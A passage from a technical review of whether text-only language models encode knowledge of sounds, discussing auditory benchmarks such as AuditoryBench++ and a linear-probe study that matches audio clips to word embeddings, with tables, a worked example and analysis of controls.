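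The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, because the models differ in much besides images and their makers disclose little about the training. GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, which is almost unrelated to sight in the human ratings. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4. Images also don't guarantee good visual ratings. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.08 between people's ratings on the visual scale and those of GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images.

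The ratings also cover only a small part of what people know about sound. If a model gives "thunder" a high rating for hearing, that shows it encodes the fact that people hear thunder, but not whether it also encodes the fact that thunder is lower in pitch than a whistle.

### AuditoryBench and borrowed sound vectors

Questions about particular sounds test this more directly. *AudioBERT* introduced AuditoryBench, a benchmark with two kinds of questions. In one, the model fills in the animal in a sentence such as "Meow is the sound a … makes". In the other, it decides whether, for example, a synthesizer typically has a higher or lower pitch than an acoustic bass. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the text-only models tested, named the right animal 21.8% of the time. Guessing would score close to zero, because the model can answer with any word. It scored 62.6% on the pitch comparisons, where guessing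 gives about 50%, and 47.7% on a separate set of pitch questions, drawn from Wikipedia, about musical instruments.

These scores don't show that language models in general lack knowledge of sound. To build the main set of pitch questions, the researchers measured the pitch of recordings and kept only the pairs that another language model, Qwen2-72B, could classify correctly, so at least one model trained to predict text could answer all of them. The labels are also imperfect. Three people checked 100 questions of each kind and judged 92% of the animal labels and 87% of the pitch labels correct.

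AudioBERT is meant to supply the auditory knowledge that BERT lacks. It finds the phrase in a question that describes a sound, retrieves a matching recording, and adds an audio encoder's vector for that recording to BERT's representation of the phrase. After training on AuditoryBench questions, it scored 36.6% on animals and 74.8% on pitch, compared with 13.5% and 60.4% for BERT alone. On the Wikipedia instruments, it scored only 55.3%.

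*Imagine to Hear* (Yoo, Ok and Lee, 2025) replaced retrieval with a model that generates a recording from the phrase. A second model checks that the recording fits the words, and the system tries again if it does not. This raised the score on the Wikipedia instruments to 76.7%. Generating a separate recording for each phrase helped in some cases. On a question comparing a guitar with a sopranissimo saxophone, separate recordings led to the right answer, while a single recording for the whole sentence blurred the two instruments and led to the wrong one.

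It is unclear how much of these gains came from sound. Both systems were trained on AuditoryBench questions, but the BERT model they were compared with was not. Yoo and colleagues also tested their system on GLUE, a set of general language tasks in which phrases about sound make up less than 5% of the words. The average score still rose from 85.0 to 88.5. They acknowledge that the extra training or the more complex model could explain this rise, and either could also explain part of the improvement on questions about sound.

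### AuditoryBench++

Ok and colleagues later provided the missing comparison in AuditoryBench++, which has five kinds of question:

- *Pitch* (3,625 questions) asks which of two instruments sounds higher, using the Wikipedia set.
- *Duration* (1,645) asks which of two sounds lasts longer. An invented example would be a car horn and a passing train.
- *Loudness* (445) asks which of two sounds is louder, such as a door slamming or a person whispering (also invented).
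- *Animal sounds* (942) asks which of four animals makes a sound such as "meow".
- *Context* (75) asks for an inference from sounds described in words. A question of this type might describe a cheering crowd and a bat hitting a ball, and ask where the listener is.

Ok and colleagues also built a system called AIR-CoT on the text-only model Qwen2.5 7B. While reasoning through a question, AIR-CoT marks any phrase that requires knowledge of a sound and inserts a vector for that phrase before continuing. The vector comes from the text half of CLAP, a model trained to match captions with recordings. AIR-CoT therefore processes no recording when it answers, but the vectors it uses come from a model trained on sound. AIR-CoT's own training questions were all about pitch, and none involved the instruments in the test.

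The table shows percentages of correct answers. "Commonest answer" is the score from always giving the most frequent answer. The third column gives the range of scores across four text-only models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The fourth gives the scores for Qwen2.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, presumably on the same pitch questions but without sound vectors.

| Task | Commonest answer | Text-only models | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | AIR-CoT |
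|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 52.1 | 42.5–57.2 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Duration | 56.1 | 53.7–55.8 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
| Loudness | 57.3 | 46.3–58.7 | 56.0 | 59.3 |
| Animal sounds | 26.7 | 56.3–72.4 | 57.9 | 71.6 |
| Context | 25.3 | 68.0–72.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |

The text-only models did far better than guessing on the animal and context questions, which also require the least knowledge of what anything sounds like. Writers often put "meow" next to "cat", and the context questions already describe the sounds. On pitch, duration and loudness, the models scored close to what they would have by always choosing the most common answer.

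Most of the improvement on pitch came without sound vectors. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5 from 42.5% to 75.3%, and AIR-CoT added another 8.6 points. Those points may not all come from the vectors, because AIR-CoT also learned to reason step by step. On context questions, AIR-CoT beat the original Qwen2.5 by 12 points, but that is only nine answers out of 75. On animals, it beat the original by about nine points, but the largest text-only model did slightly better than AIR-CoT.

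The vectors borrowed from CLAP gave no clear benefit on duration or loudness. Ok and colleagues' explanation is that these vectors mostly represent what kind of sound something is and capture its timing and level poorly.

### When a wrong answer does not mean missing information

Pavlick distinguishes, as cognitive scientists do, between performance (what a system does on a task) and competence (the underlying ability). Errors alone reveal little about competence. The wording of a question may also affect the model's answers, including whether it asks the model to imagine hearing the sound.

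On the pitch task, always choosing the same answer would have scored at least 47.9%, so Qwen2.5's original 42.5% was worse than uninformative guessing. Unless many of its replies were unusable, its answers must have been negatively correlated with the correct ones. Fine-tuning on other instruments then raised its score to 75.3%, so the low original score does not show that Qwen2.5 lacked the relevant information. That information may still have been largely verbal, because words like "soprano" and "bass" in an instrument's name often reveal the answer.

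Wu and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of words. On a separate set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's overall pattern of similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and the model's ratings improved on every scale, including hearing. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The ratings are only numbers, so the model probably already had much of the information it needed about the new words. Fine-tuning on questions and answers instead of ratings did not improve its hearing ratings, which suggests that the form of the task matters a good deal. GPT-4o-mini is not a text-only model, so these results are indirect evidence about text-only models.

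The failures on duration and loudness are more persistent, but they are weak evidence that the models fail because they cannot hear. Ok and colleagues also gave the questions, in text only, to three models that had been trained on audio. These models scored between 50.4% and 56.8% on duration and between 53.5% and 58.0% on loudness, no better than the text-only models. The questions may be part of the problem. The correct answers for loudness came from the peak level of recordings, which depends on microphone placement and editing. The published results include no human scores, so it is unclear how well a person with normal hearing would do. Training a model on the questions changed the conclusion for pitch, but nobody ran that test for duration or loudness.

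Results from a few small models are also weak evidence about language models in general, since *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* reports that auditory knowledge varies substantially between model families. The hearing gap that Xu and colleagues measured is still a valid finding about how four widely used models answered without further training. However, the ratings cannot be used to determine whether the models' vectors contained better information than the ratings showed.

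None of this affects Bender and Koller's argument, which does not depend on models making errors. It would apply just as well to a text-only model that answered every question in AuditoryBench++ correctly. For the same reason, it is no evidence against the claim that such a model's vectors mirror how sounds relate to one another.

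## Matching audio clips to words with a linear probe

Ngo and Kim tested that claim. They trained a linear probe to match recordings with the names of their sources, then gave it recordings from classes of sound that were not in its training data. With the best pair of models, the probe ranked the right name in its top three out of 144 for about 25% of the clips, compared with 2% for guessing. It ranked the right name first for only about 4%.

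Each test pairs one language model with one audio encoder. The language model supplies a vector for each name, taken from the phrase "the sound of …", and the audio encoder supplies a vector for each clip. The two sets of vectors can't be compared directly, because they have different lengths and the fifth number in a text vector doesn't correspond to the fifth number in an audio vector. They can match only in how the vectors are arranged, for example if harp lies near guitar and far from thunder in both spaces.

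### Lining up two spaces with a rotation

As a preliminary check, Ngo and Kim used Procrustes analysis, which turns one cloud of points to fit another as closely as possible. They averaged the audio vectors of all the clips in a class, so that each class had one point in each space. A rotation needs the same number of coordinates on both sides, so they used principal component analysis to compress both sets to n coordinates, where n is the number of classes. The text vectors then form the rows of a matrix T and the audio vectors the rows of a matrix A. Procrustes analysis finds the matrix Q that minimises

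‖TQ − A‖²

among all orthogonal matrices, the matrices for rotations and reflections. The problem has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of TᵀA is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ.

They plotted the result for BERT and PaSST in two dimensions. The fit was far from perfect, but they saw enough resemblance, for example among the musical instruments, to continue. The plot alone is weak evidence. With 100 classes, a rotation has 4,950 independent angles, so it could partly align even two unrelated sets of points. The fit also used every class, leaving none to test it on.

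### The contrastive probe

The main probe is more flexible and uses two linear maps. W₁ sends a text vector t into a common space, and W₂ sends an audio vector a into the same space. The probe then scores the pair by cosine similarity:

sim(t, a) = (W₁t · W₂a) / (‖W₁t‖ ‖W₂a‖)

The score is 1 when the two mapped vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The maps can stretch the directions that help with the match and shrink the others, which a rotation cannot do.

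Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to reduce a contrastive loss. For a class c with text vector t and a matching clip a, the loss is

L = −sim(t, a)/τ + log Σ exp(sim(t, a′)/τ)

where the sum runs over clips a′ from other classes, called negatives. The first term falls as the name and its own clip get closer. The second rises when the name is close to the wrong clips, and because of the exponential, the closest wrong clip contributes most. The temperature τ controls how strongly it dominates. A lower temperature concentrates the loss on the wrong clips that are hardest to tell from the right one.

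Ngo and Kim call this the standard contrastive loss, but their formula differs slightly from the usual one. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the sum also includes the matching pair. Including that pair keeps the loss above zero, but both versions reward the same arrangement of names and clips.

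The maps stay fixed after training. To test a clip from a held-out class, one ranks all the candidate names by their similarity to the clip. The clip counts towards accuracy@3 if the right name is in the top three. The training loss instead compares one name with many clips, so it encourages the right ranking of names only indirectly, which may lower accuracy somewhat.

### A worked example

Suppose each text and audio vector has only two numbers, and the probe trains on one clip each of a guitar, thunder and a dog. Also suppose W₁ leaves the text vectors unchanged, so training only has to find W₂.

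| Class | Text vector | Clip vector | Clip after trained W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | (3, 1) | (0.5, 3) | (3, 1) |
| thunder | (−1, 3) | (1.5, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| dog | (−2, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −2) |

Suppose W₂ also initially leaves its input unchanged. The name "guitar" then has a similarity of 0.47 with the guitar clip, 0.61 with the thunder clip and −0.71 with the dog clip. With τ = 0.2, the first term of the loss is −2.34 and the second is 3.07, so the loss for "guitar" is 0.73. The thunder clip accounts for nearly all of the second term, so training mostly moves the thunder clip away from "guitar" and the guitar clip towards it.

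A map that swaps a clip's two numbers and then doubles the second gives every clip exactly the same vector as its name. The similarities for "guitar" become 1, 0 and −0.89, and the loss falls to −4.99.

The held-out class is harp. Its text vector is (3, 2), and W₂ maps a harp clip's vector from (0.9, 2.5) to (2.5, 1.8). The clip's similarity is 1.00 to "harp", 0.95 to "guitar", 0.30 to "thunder" and −0.99 to "dog", so the probe classifies it correctly. This works because harp has roughly the same position relative to the other classes in both spaces. If the language model's vector for "harp" had been (−4, −3), the same maps would have fitted the three training classes just as well, but "harp" would have ranked last.

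The probe maps a second harp clip, with the vector (0.6, 3), to (3, 1.2). This point is slightly closer to "guitar" (0.998) than to "harp" (0.979), so the clip counts as wrong under accuracy@1 but correct under accuracy@2. Such near misses were common in the real experiment.

Procrustes analysis does worse here. It gets even the first harp clip wrong, ranking "guitar" first at 0.993 and "harp" second at 0.989. The best rotation or reflection for the three training pairs comes close to swapping the two numbers, but it cannot double one of them.

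### Sounds and models in the experiment

The recordings came from FSD50K, whose clips last between 0.3 and 30 seconds. Ngo and Kim used the 100 classes with the most clips, each of which had at least 117. They trained on 70 of these classes, chosen at random, and held out the other 30. At test time, the candidates were the names of the 144 most common classes, which included the 70 training classes, the 30 held-out classes and 44 others. Random guessing gives an accuracy@3 of 3/144, or 2.08%. They repeated the procedure with five random splits and averaged the results.

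They also used spare clips from the training classes to choose the learning rate, the temperature (0.07 or 0.2), the number of negatives (64 or 128) and when to stop training. The held-out classes did not influence these choices. This is conservative, because the settings that work best on the training classes may not work best on new ones.

The ten sets of text vectors came from word2vec, two versions of GloVe (trained on 42 billion and 840 billion tokens), two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and LLaMA-7B. The audio vectors came from AudioMAE with and without further training on labels, from PaSST, and from PANN, a convolutional network trained on AudioSet's labels.

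The held-out classes were new to the probe, but the supervised encoders had probably already learned to separate most of them, because FSD50K takes its classes from AudioSet's scheme and PaSST had trained on FSD50K itself. The encoders learned the classes as numbered categories, so they were not taught which name belongs to which group of clips, but this training still made the groups more distinct and therefore easier to match.

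### How often the probe found the right name

The table shows accuracy@3 on held-out classes, in per cent.

| Text vectors | AudioMAE | AudioMAE, fine-tuned | PaSST | PANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 6 | 8 | 17 | 3 |
| GloVe, 42B tokens | 8 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| GloVe, 840B tokens | 7 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| BERT | 7 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| BERT Large | 8 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 13 | 25 | 6 |
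| T5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| T5 Large | 8 | 11 | 21 | 5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 9 | 13 | 24 | 6 |

Every language model scored far above chance with PaSST and clearly above chance with both versions of AudioMAE. With PANN, most scores were only a few points above chance. Accuracy@1 was between 1% and 4% throughout, compared with 0.7% for guessing.

Within the BERT, GPT-2 and T5 families, the larger model scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons across the four audio encoders, and the exception was BERT with PANN. GPT-2 improved from 15% to 25% with PaSST, but T5 gained only one point, which is within the standard error. Size did not predict much across families. GPT-2 XL scored about as well as LLaMA-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters. With PaSST, they differed by one point, which is also within the standard error.

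Perhaps the most surprising results are those for word2vec and GloVe, which are little more than embedding tables. With PaSST, GloVe did better than the smaller BERT and GPT-2 models. Much of the structure the probe uses must therefore already be present in simple statistics about which words occur together.

### What the controls exclude

The probe matched more than 97% of clips to the right name in most of its training classes. This is almost no evidence about the quality of the language model's vectors, because 70 names are few compared with the hundreds of numbers in each vector, and a linear map can send almost any set of 70 text vectors to whatever positions the match requires. *Platonic Reasoning* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves more generally that when the number of distinct texts is at most one more than the number of dimensions, all encoders that give the texts suitably independent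 vectors can match another modality equally well, provided that the same texts are used for fitting and testing. Distinguishing a good text encoder from an arbitrary one therefore requires testing on held-out names.

As a control, Ngo and Kim shuffled the text vectors among the names. Accuracy@3 on held-out classes was then between 1% and 4%, around the chance level. For PaSST and AudioMAE, accuracy was clearly higher with the real vectors than with the shuffled ones. For PANN the difference was small, and with word2vec both versions scored 3%.

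Shuffling does not rule out that shared words in the names raise the score. "Female speech" shares a word with "male speech", and "bass guitar" shares one with "acoustic guitar", so averaging over the tokens of each name will tend to give these pairs similar vectors even in a model that encodes nothing about sound. Shuffling destroys this similarity along with everything else, so it doesn't measure how much of the score depends on it.

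A second control used randomly initialised models and scored between 1% and 3%. Pairing an untrained language model with a trained audio encoder would test the wording explanation well, because shared words would still produce similar vectors. But Ngo and Kim describe the models as random "language/audio models", so it is unclear whether one or both were untrained. If both were, the audio vectors also lacked most of their useful structure, and the control provides little evidence about the wording explanation.

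But wording cannot explain all of the successes. In one split, GPT-2 XL and PaSST ranked "dishes" in the top three for 90% of the clips of dishes, even though the closest training names were "cutlery", "keys jangling" and "sink".

### Which sounds the probe matched

The results varied greatly between classes. The table shows the six held-out classes with the highest accuracy@1 for GPT-2 XL and PaSST in one split, along with the training classes nearest to each in text and in sound.

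| Held-out class | Acc@1 | Acc@3 | Nearest in text | Nearest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female speech | 71% | 98% | male speech, yell, child speech | male speech, yell, child speech |
| Dishes | 25% | 90% | cutlery, keys jangling, sink | cutlery, keys jangling, rattle |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 9% | 64% | subway, bus, train | subway, gunshot, bus |
| Scissors | 5% | 45% | cutlery, keys jangling, hammer | cutlery, keys jangling, rattle |
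| Stream | 3% | 34% | drip, splash, waves | splash, waves, water tap |
| Bass drum | 2% | 91% | drum kit, snare drum, acoustic guitar | drum kit, snare drum, rattle |

None of the other 24 classes exceeded 2% at accuracy@1. If each class counts equally, female speech alone accounted for roughly half of the average in this split. The probe correctly names one or two kinds of new sound fairly often and the rest almost never, so the overall accuracy@1 of about 4% doesn't mean that it gets any given new sound right one time in 25.

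The bass drum clips show why accuracy@3 is so much higher than accuracy@1. The probe ranked the right name first for 2% of these clips but in the top three for 91%. The likely reason is that it had learned to map drum sounds close to "drum kit" and "snare drum", so those names usually ranked just above "bass drum". It had no training that would separate the new name from these familiar ones. Accuracy@1 would probably have been much higher if the test had offered only the 30 held-out names.

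Human speech and musical instruments tended to score well across all five splits, but harp scored zero in a split with GPT-2 XL and PANN. Its neighbours in text were sensible (glockenspiel, piano and marimba), while its neighbours in sound were organ, chirp and glockenspiel. Wind also scored zero in that split. Its nearest neighbour in text was "wind instrument", more likely because of the shared word than because of anything about the sounds.

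The nearest classes in the table overlap heavily between text and sound, which is the structural similarity the experiment tested for. But they also mostly belong to the same category, and that alone could explain the successes.

Ngo and Kim also asked whether different language models succeed on the same classes. For each pair of models, they ranked the held-out classes by each model's accuracy and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlations were generally high, and usually highest between models in the same family. This suggests there may be a common set of classes whose sounds language models represent well.

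A simpler explanation for at least part of this agreement is that all the language models were tested with the same audio vectors and the same split. If an encoder groups the clips of a class badly, or if a class has no close relative among the 70 training classes, every language model will do badly on it. Female speech, for example, would presumably be harder for all of them if male speech were not in the training set. These shared difficulties would make the rankings agree even if the language models had little in common.

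### Why the audio encoder matters so much

The choice of audio encoder affected accuracy@3 more than the choice of language model did. Averaged over the ten sets of text vectors, accuracy@3 was 7.6% for AudioMAE, 10.6% for its fine-tuned version, 19.9% for PaSST and 4.6% for PANN.

In *Platonic Reasoning*, Balestriero and LeCun prove that a frozen encoder of one modality limits how well any encoder of another modality can match it, however many pairs connect them. A recording's vector may reflect the room, the microphone and the tune, and the word "guitar" cannot predict any of these. The more of the audio vector these details take up, the lower the limit. A low score can therefore come from the audio encoder even when the language model represents the sounds well.

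Fine-tuning AudioMAE on labels improved the score with all ten sets of text vectors, which Ngo and Kim attribute to the human distinctions in the labels. They explain PaSST's lead the same way, but that comparison is much more confounded. PaSST also started from a network trained on photographs and had trained on the collection that supplied the test clips, and nobody has separated these effects.

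PANN did worst, although it is supervised. Ngo and Kim suggest this may be because it takes raw waveforms, whereas the other encoders take spectrograms, or because it is a convolutional network and not a transformer.

The first reason is mistaken. They used the CNN14 version. *PANNs* (Kong, Cao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CNN14, lists its input as a log-mel spectrogram of 1,000 time frames and 64 frequency bands. (The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as listeners perceive pitch.) *E-PANNs* (2023), a later work on making these networks smaller, describes the input the same way. Kong and colleagues did build other networks that take waveforms, such as LeeNet and Wavegram-CNN.

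The second reason is possible but untested, because PANN was the only convolutional network in the comparison. CNN14 is unlikely to represent sounds badly, since it learned to recognise 527 classes from 1.9 million clips, and Kong and colleagues found that their networks transferred well to six other audio tasks. The problem may lie in how the experiment extracted or scaled its vectors. Until someone checks, the PANN scores are poor evidence about either language models or supervised audio encoders.

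### Linear, non-linear and Procrustes probes

Ngo and Kim also ran the held-out test with two other probes. One was made non-linear by setting negative numbers to zero after the maps. The other was the Procrustes rotation, now fitted only to the training classes. The table gives accuracy@3 in per cent, averaged over the language models.

| Audio encoder | Linear | Non-linear | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
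| AudioMAE | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| AudioMAE, fine-tuned | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| PaSST | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| PANN | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The published table has the first two rows in the opposite order from the table above, with 11% for AudioMAE and 8% for the fine-tuned version. This contradicts both the appendix, where the individual results average 7.6% for AudioMAE and 10.6% for the fine-tuned version, and the paper's statement that fine-tuning helped. The two labels appear to be switched, so the table above corrects them, assuming that the whole rows were swapped.

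The non-linear probe never beat the linear one. The extra flexibility probably helped it fit the training names without helping on new ones.

The Procrustes results are more informative. With PaSST, a rotation scored 17%, close to the linear maps' 20%, so the two spaces must already have had fairly similar shapes. With self-supervised AudioMAE, the rotation scored 3%, barely above chance, and any match appears only after the linear maps reweight the directions.

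This pattern fits another theorem by Balestriero and LeCun, that a rotation is the best possible map only if text can predict everything in the audio vector. Otherwise, a map that also shrinks the unpredictable directions does better. Training on labels encourages PaSST to discard details that do not affect the category, so a rotation should perform closer to the best map with PaSST than with AudioMAE, which is self-supervised. The theorem assumes idealised vectors and an ideal map, so the fit is only suggestive.

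The scores of all three probes probably understate how much structure the spaces share. A text vector from GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers, but the vectors for 70 training names can vary along at most 70 independent directions. A new name will usually also differ from them along other directions, which training does not teach the probe to map. More training names might therefore raise the score without any change to the language model. The scores also can't be compared with a known maximum, because Ngo and Kim did not test a text encoder trained on sound.

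### Later tests and newer models

The experiment used language models released between 2013 (word2vec) and 2023 (LLaMA-7B), and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer ones.

In November 2026, Mashiah and colleagues made the closest later comparison, between 24 text models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA, and 15 audio encoders, including AudioMAE. They measured mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, with k = 50, on two collections of captioned clips, Clotho and AudioCaps, rather than training a probe. Even in this study, the newest text models date from 2023.

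Across all 24 text models, model size was almost unrelated to alignment with the audio encoders, with a rank correlation of 0.05 on Clotho and −0.08 on AudioCaps. This is compatible with the earlier finding that size helps within a family, because differences between families can hide that effect in the pooled data.

A text model's ability to group paraphrases of the same caption predicted alignment much better. Mashiah and colleagues had a language model rephrase each caption five times, then used a contrastive loss to measure how well each text model kept the versions of a caption together and apart from other captions. The rank correlations between this ability and alignment with the audio encoders were 0.92 on Clotho and 0.80 on AudioCaps. Models trained specifically to give related sentences similar vectors did better than models of similar size trained to predict the next word. Vectors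 taken straight from a model like GPT-2 may therefore poorly reflect what the model has learned about sounds, since its training doesn't require phrases with similar meanings to have similar vectors.

The comparison between the two kinds of training has a weakness. Balestriero and LeCun avoid sentence models of the first kind because at least one popular example was trained on pairs that include photo captions. If a model must give similar vectors to two people's descriptions of the same picture, the choice of pairs gives it information about the world beyond the text. This would matter most for alignment with images, but descriptions of the same scene could also teach a model something about which sound sources belong together.

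Balestriero and LeCun compared 30 newer language models (0.5 billion to 284 billion parameters) with the image encoder DINOv2 by counting shared neighbours. Qwen2.5-72B scored highest, at 0.169, and more recent models such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower. A text encoder with 109 million parameters reached 0.188 after training on Wikipedia sentences and on a text-only language model's descriptions of imaginary photographs to match them. If sound behaves like images, rerunning the probe with the newest models would not necessarily give higher scores.

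Balestriero and LeCun also matched sounds with text. They trained small text encoders on AudioCaps captions without the recordings, then used a rotation to connect each one to an audio encoder trained without text. An encoder trained to give two parts of the same caption similar vectors ranked the right caption first for 5.2% of validation clips. Training on a language model's rewritings of the captions raised this to 7.7%. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-2 XL's 4%, because that task was naming classes, but exact matches were rare in both. They also used the nearest caption to describe unfamiliar clips, which worked better than choosing a description without hearing the clip only once they had about 300 matched pairs for fitting the rotation.

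## Whether the match reflects sound or only categories

A probe can rank the right name highly without any information about what the thing sounds like. Suppose a language model places "harp", "guitar" and "piano" close together because writers discuss them all as instruments, and an audio encoder places recordings of them close together because they are all music. A linear map that lines up these clusters will also send recordings of a new instrument to roughly the right region. On this category reading, both spaces sort things into the same broad groups, such as instruments, voices and machines, and the match does not depend on whether a harp sounds more like a guitar or an organ.

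On the acoustic reading, the language model's space also reflects how similar the sounds themselves are. "Harp" would then be closest to the instruments that sound most like it, and "fireworks" could be close to "thunder" even though one is entertainment and the other is weather. The two readings are hard to tell apart because things in the same category often sound alike.

### How far the category alone would get a probe

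If the 144 candidate names in Ngo and Kim's experiment were divided into 12 groups of 12, a probe could reach an accuracy@3 of 25% by identifying only the group. It would always rank the names from the clip's group first, but in random order, so the right name would be in the top three with probability 3/12. The best score in the experiment, from GPT-2 XL and PaSST, was also 25%.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of groups.

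| Equal groups | Names in each | Accuracy@1 | Accuracy@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure guessing) | 144 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 36 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 24 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 12 | 8.3% | 25% |
| 24 | 6 | 16.7% | 50% |

The best score with AudioMAE, which was trained without labels, was 10%. A probe could reach that score by identifying which of about five groups a clip belongs to.

These groups are invented, and the calculation does not show that the real probe worked this way. It also leaves out the real probe's apparent bias toward names in its training set. About six of the 12 names in each group would be training names. If those always outranked the held-out names, a probe that could identify only the group would never rank a held-out name in the top three. A probe with a strong bias toward training names would need narrower groups, or some information about the order within them, to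 reach 25%.

### Evidence for the category reading

Training on human labels improved AudioMAE's match with text, and PaSST, which had the most training on labels, scored highest. PANN is an exception to this pattern, but its scores are doubtful evidence.

The training labels include broad categories. All the supervised encoders trained on AudioSet, where "Music" and "Speech" are particularly common labels (Fonseca, Favory and colleagues, 2020, *FSD50K*). PaSST also trained on FSD50K. According to *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025), 144 of its 200 classes are specific sounds and 56 are broader groupings. PaSST therefore probably learned to assign some clips to a broad group as well as to recognise the particular source, even for classes that Ngo and Kim held out from the probe.

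This does not settle the question, because labels also teach fine distinctions. An encoder that has to separate a bass guitar from an acoustic guitar must use differences in their sound. Training on labels also pulls the clips of each class closer together, which should help a probe whether the match reflects sound or only categories. Ngo and Kim's explanation, that labels make an encoder more auditory, is also consistent with labels teaching fine distinctions, since people hear more than broad categories.

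The success of simple word vectors fits well with the view that the match reflects only categories. With PaSST, the larger GloVe model reached 21%, compared with 25% for GPT-2 XL. GloVe learns from which words occur near each other, and the names of instruments occur near many of the same words (orchestra, concert, play) whatever the instruments sound like. But some neighbouring words describe sound. If writers often use "boom" near both "thunder" and "cannon", GloVe can learn something about their sound without representing whole sentences. Its score does not show which co-occurrences matter.

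The gap between accuracy@1 and accuracy@3 also seems to support the category explanation, because a probe that can identify only a sound's group should often rank the right name near the top but not first. With GPT-2 XL and the fine-tuned AudioMAE, for example, the probe ranked "giggle" first for 4% of its clips but in the top three for 72%. The nearest training classes were crying, coughing and screaming, which are all human sounds.

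This evidence is weaker than it seems. Random order within a group would make accuracy@3 three times accuracy@1, but for GPT-2 XL and PaSST it was about six times. The preference for training names can explain the extra gap, and it would produce a gap whether the match reflects sound or only categories. Giggling can sound a lot like crying, so a probe that followed acoustic similarity might make the same mistakes.

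### Evidence for something finer

The results from AudioMAE trained without labels are the main evidence against the idea that the match reflects only categories. The encoder had only learned to fill in hidden patches of spectrograms, with no labels grouping a harmonica and an organ as instruments. Yet all ten sets of text vectors scored between 6% and 10% with it, compared with 2% for guessing.

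In one split with GPT-2 XL, the held-out classes that did best were these:

| Held-out class | Acc@1 | Acc@3 | Nearest training classes in sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female speech | 75% | 93% | male speech, yell, whispering |
| Bass guitar | 19% | 78% | acoustic guitar, bowed string, drum kit |
| Stream | 9% | 64% | water tap, waves, sink |
| Fireworks | 4% | 55% | gunshot, thunder, hammer |
| Burping | 4% | 34% | chewing, rattle, livestock |
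| Harmonica | 2% | 23% | wind instrument, snare drum, organ |

For female speech and bass guitar, accuracy@1 is well above the 8.3% expected from choosing at random within a group of 12. The probe had to rank "bass guitar" above "acoustic guitar" and "electric guitar", which it had trained on. This suggests that the two spaces share some structure within a category. However, both are among the six best of 30 classes, and some classes will do well by luck. If a class's name happens to lie on the correct side of the closest competing name, the probe can rank it first for most of its clips.

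The encoder's vectors can separate categories even without labelled training. Voices share harmonics and a syllable rhythm, and many machines hum steadily, so broad groups are partly visible in a spectrogram. Differences in how people record sounds may also help. Fonseca and colleagues describe the clips on Freesound, the website FSD50K comes from, as very varied in recording equipment and acoustic conditions. If musicians tend to record instruments in quiet rooms and other people record traffic outdoors, the background alone partly indicates the category.

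Labels can also affect the match through the probe, which trains on clips paired with their names. Its two linear maps can learn to strengthen whichever parts of AudioMAE's vectors separate instruments from machines. The Procrustes rotation cannot strengthen or weaken any part of the vectors, so it would be a good check, but its result is uncertain. Ngo and Kim's published table gives 9% for the rotation with AudioMAE and 11% for the linear maps, which would mean that most of the match remains without this strengthening. If the table's two AudioMAE rows are switched, as the appendix suggests, the rotation gets 3% and the linear maps get 8%, and the match depends much more on what the probe learned from the named clips.

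#### Fireworks, gunshots and thunder

Fireworks seem to support the acoustic reading, because their nearest training classes were gunshot and thunder on both the sound side and the text side. Thunder is the stronger evidence, since it shares a loud, low boom with fireworks but little else, whereas gunshot is also close by category: Google's AudioSet hierarchy lists both gunshot and fireworks under *Explosion*. A language model could have learned the resemblance between thunder and fireworks from writers who compare the two, which is how we would expect a model to learn acoustic similarity from text. The third neighbour on the text side was "keys jangling", which fits neither reading.

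These lists of text neighbours change with the audio encoder, which is a problem because GPT-2 XL's own vectors don't depend on it. For "bass guitar", the nearest names were acoustic guitar, electric guitar and snare drum when the probe used AudioMAE, and electric guitar, drum kit and snare drum when it used the fine-tuned AudioMAE. The lists of sound neighbours show that all four names were in the training set both times, so a difference in the available names doesn't explain the change. Ngo and Kim must have measured the distances after the probe had moved the names into the common space.

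The probe learned to put each training name where its own clips are. If thunder clips and gunshot clips are close together, the probe will put the names "thunder" and "gunshot" close together too, wherever they were in GPT-2 XL's original space. When it places "fireworks" correctly, the name and its clips will almost automatically have much the same neighbours. This overlap therefore mostly reflects the probe's success on fireworks and is weak evidence about the original space.

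#### Speech in the audio data

Ngo and Kim also point out that the audio encoders were not completely independent of language. AudioSet contains a great deal of human speech, with labels such as conversation and narration. If someone says "harp" in a recording of one, an encoder trained on it could learn to connect the word with the sound. AudioMAE seems unlikely to have learned many word meanings by filling in patches of spectrograms, but nobody has measured the effect. Such associations could make the spaces match for a reason unrelated to how harps sound. Ngo and Kim suggest repeating the experiment with an audio model trained on no speech.

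### Coarse agreement in larger collections

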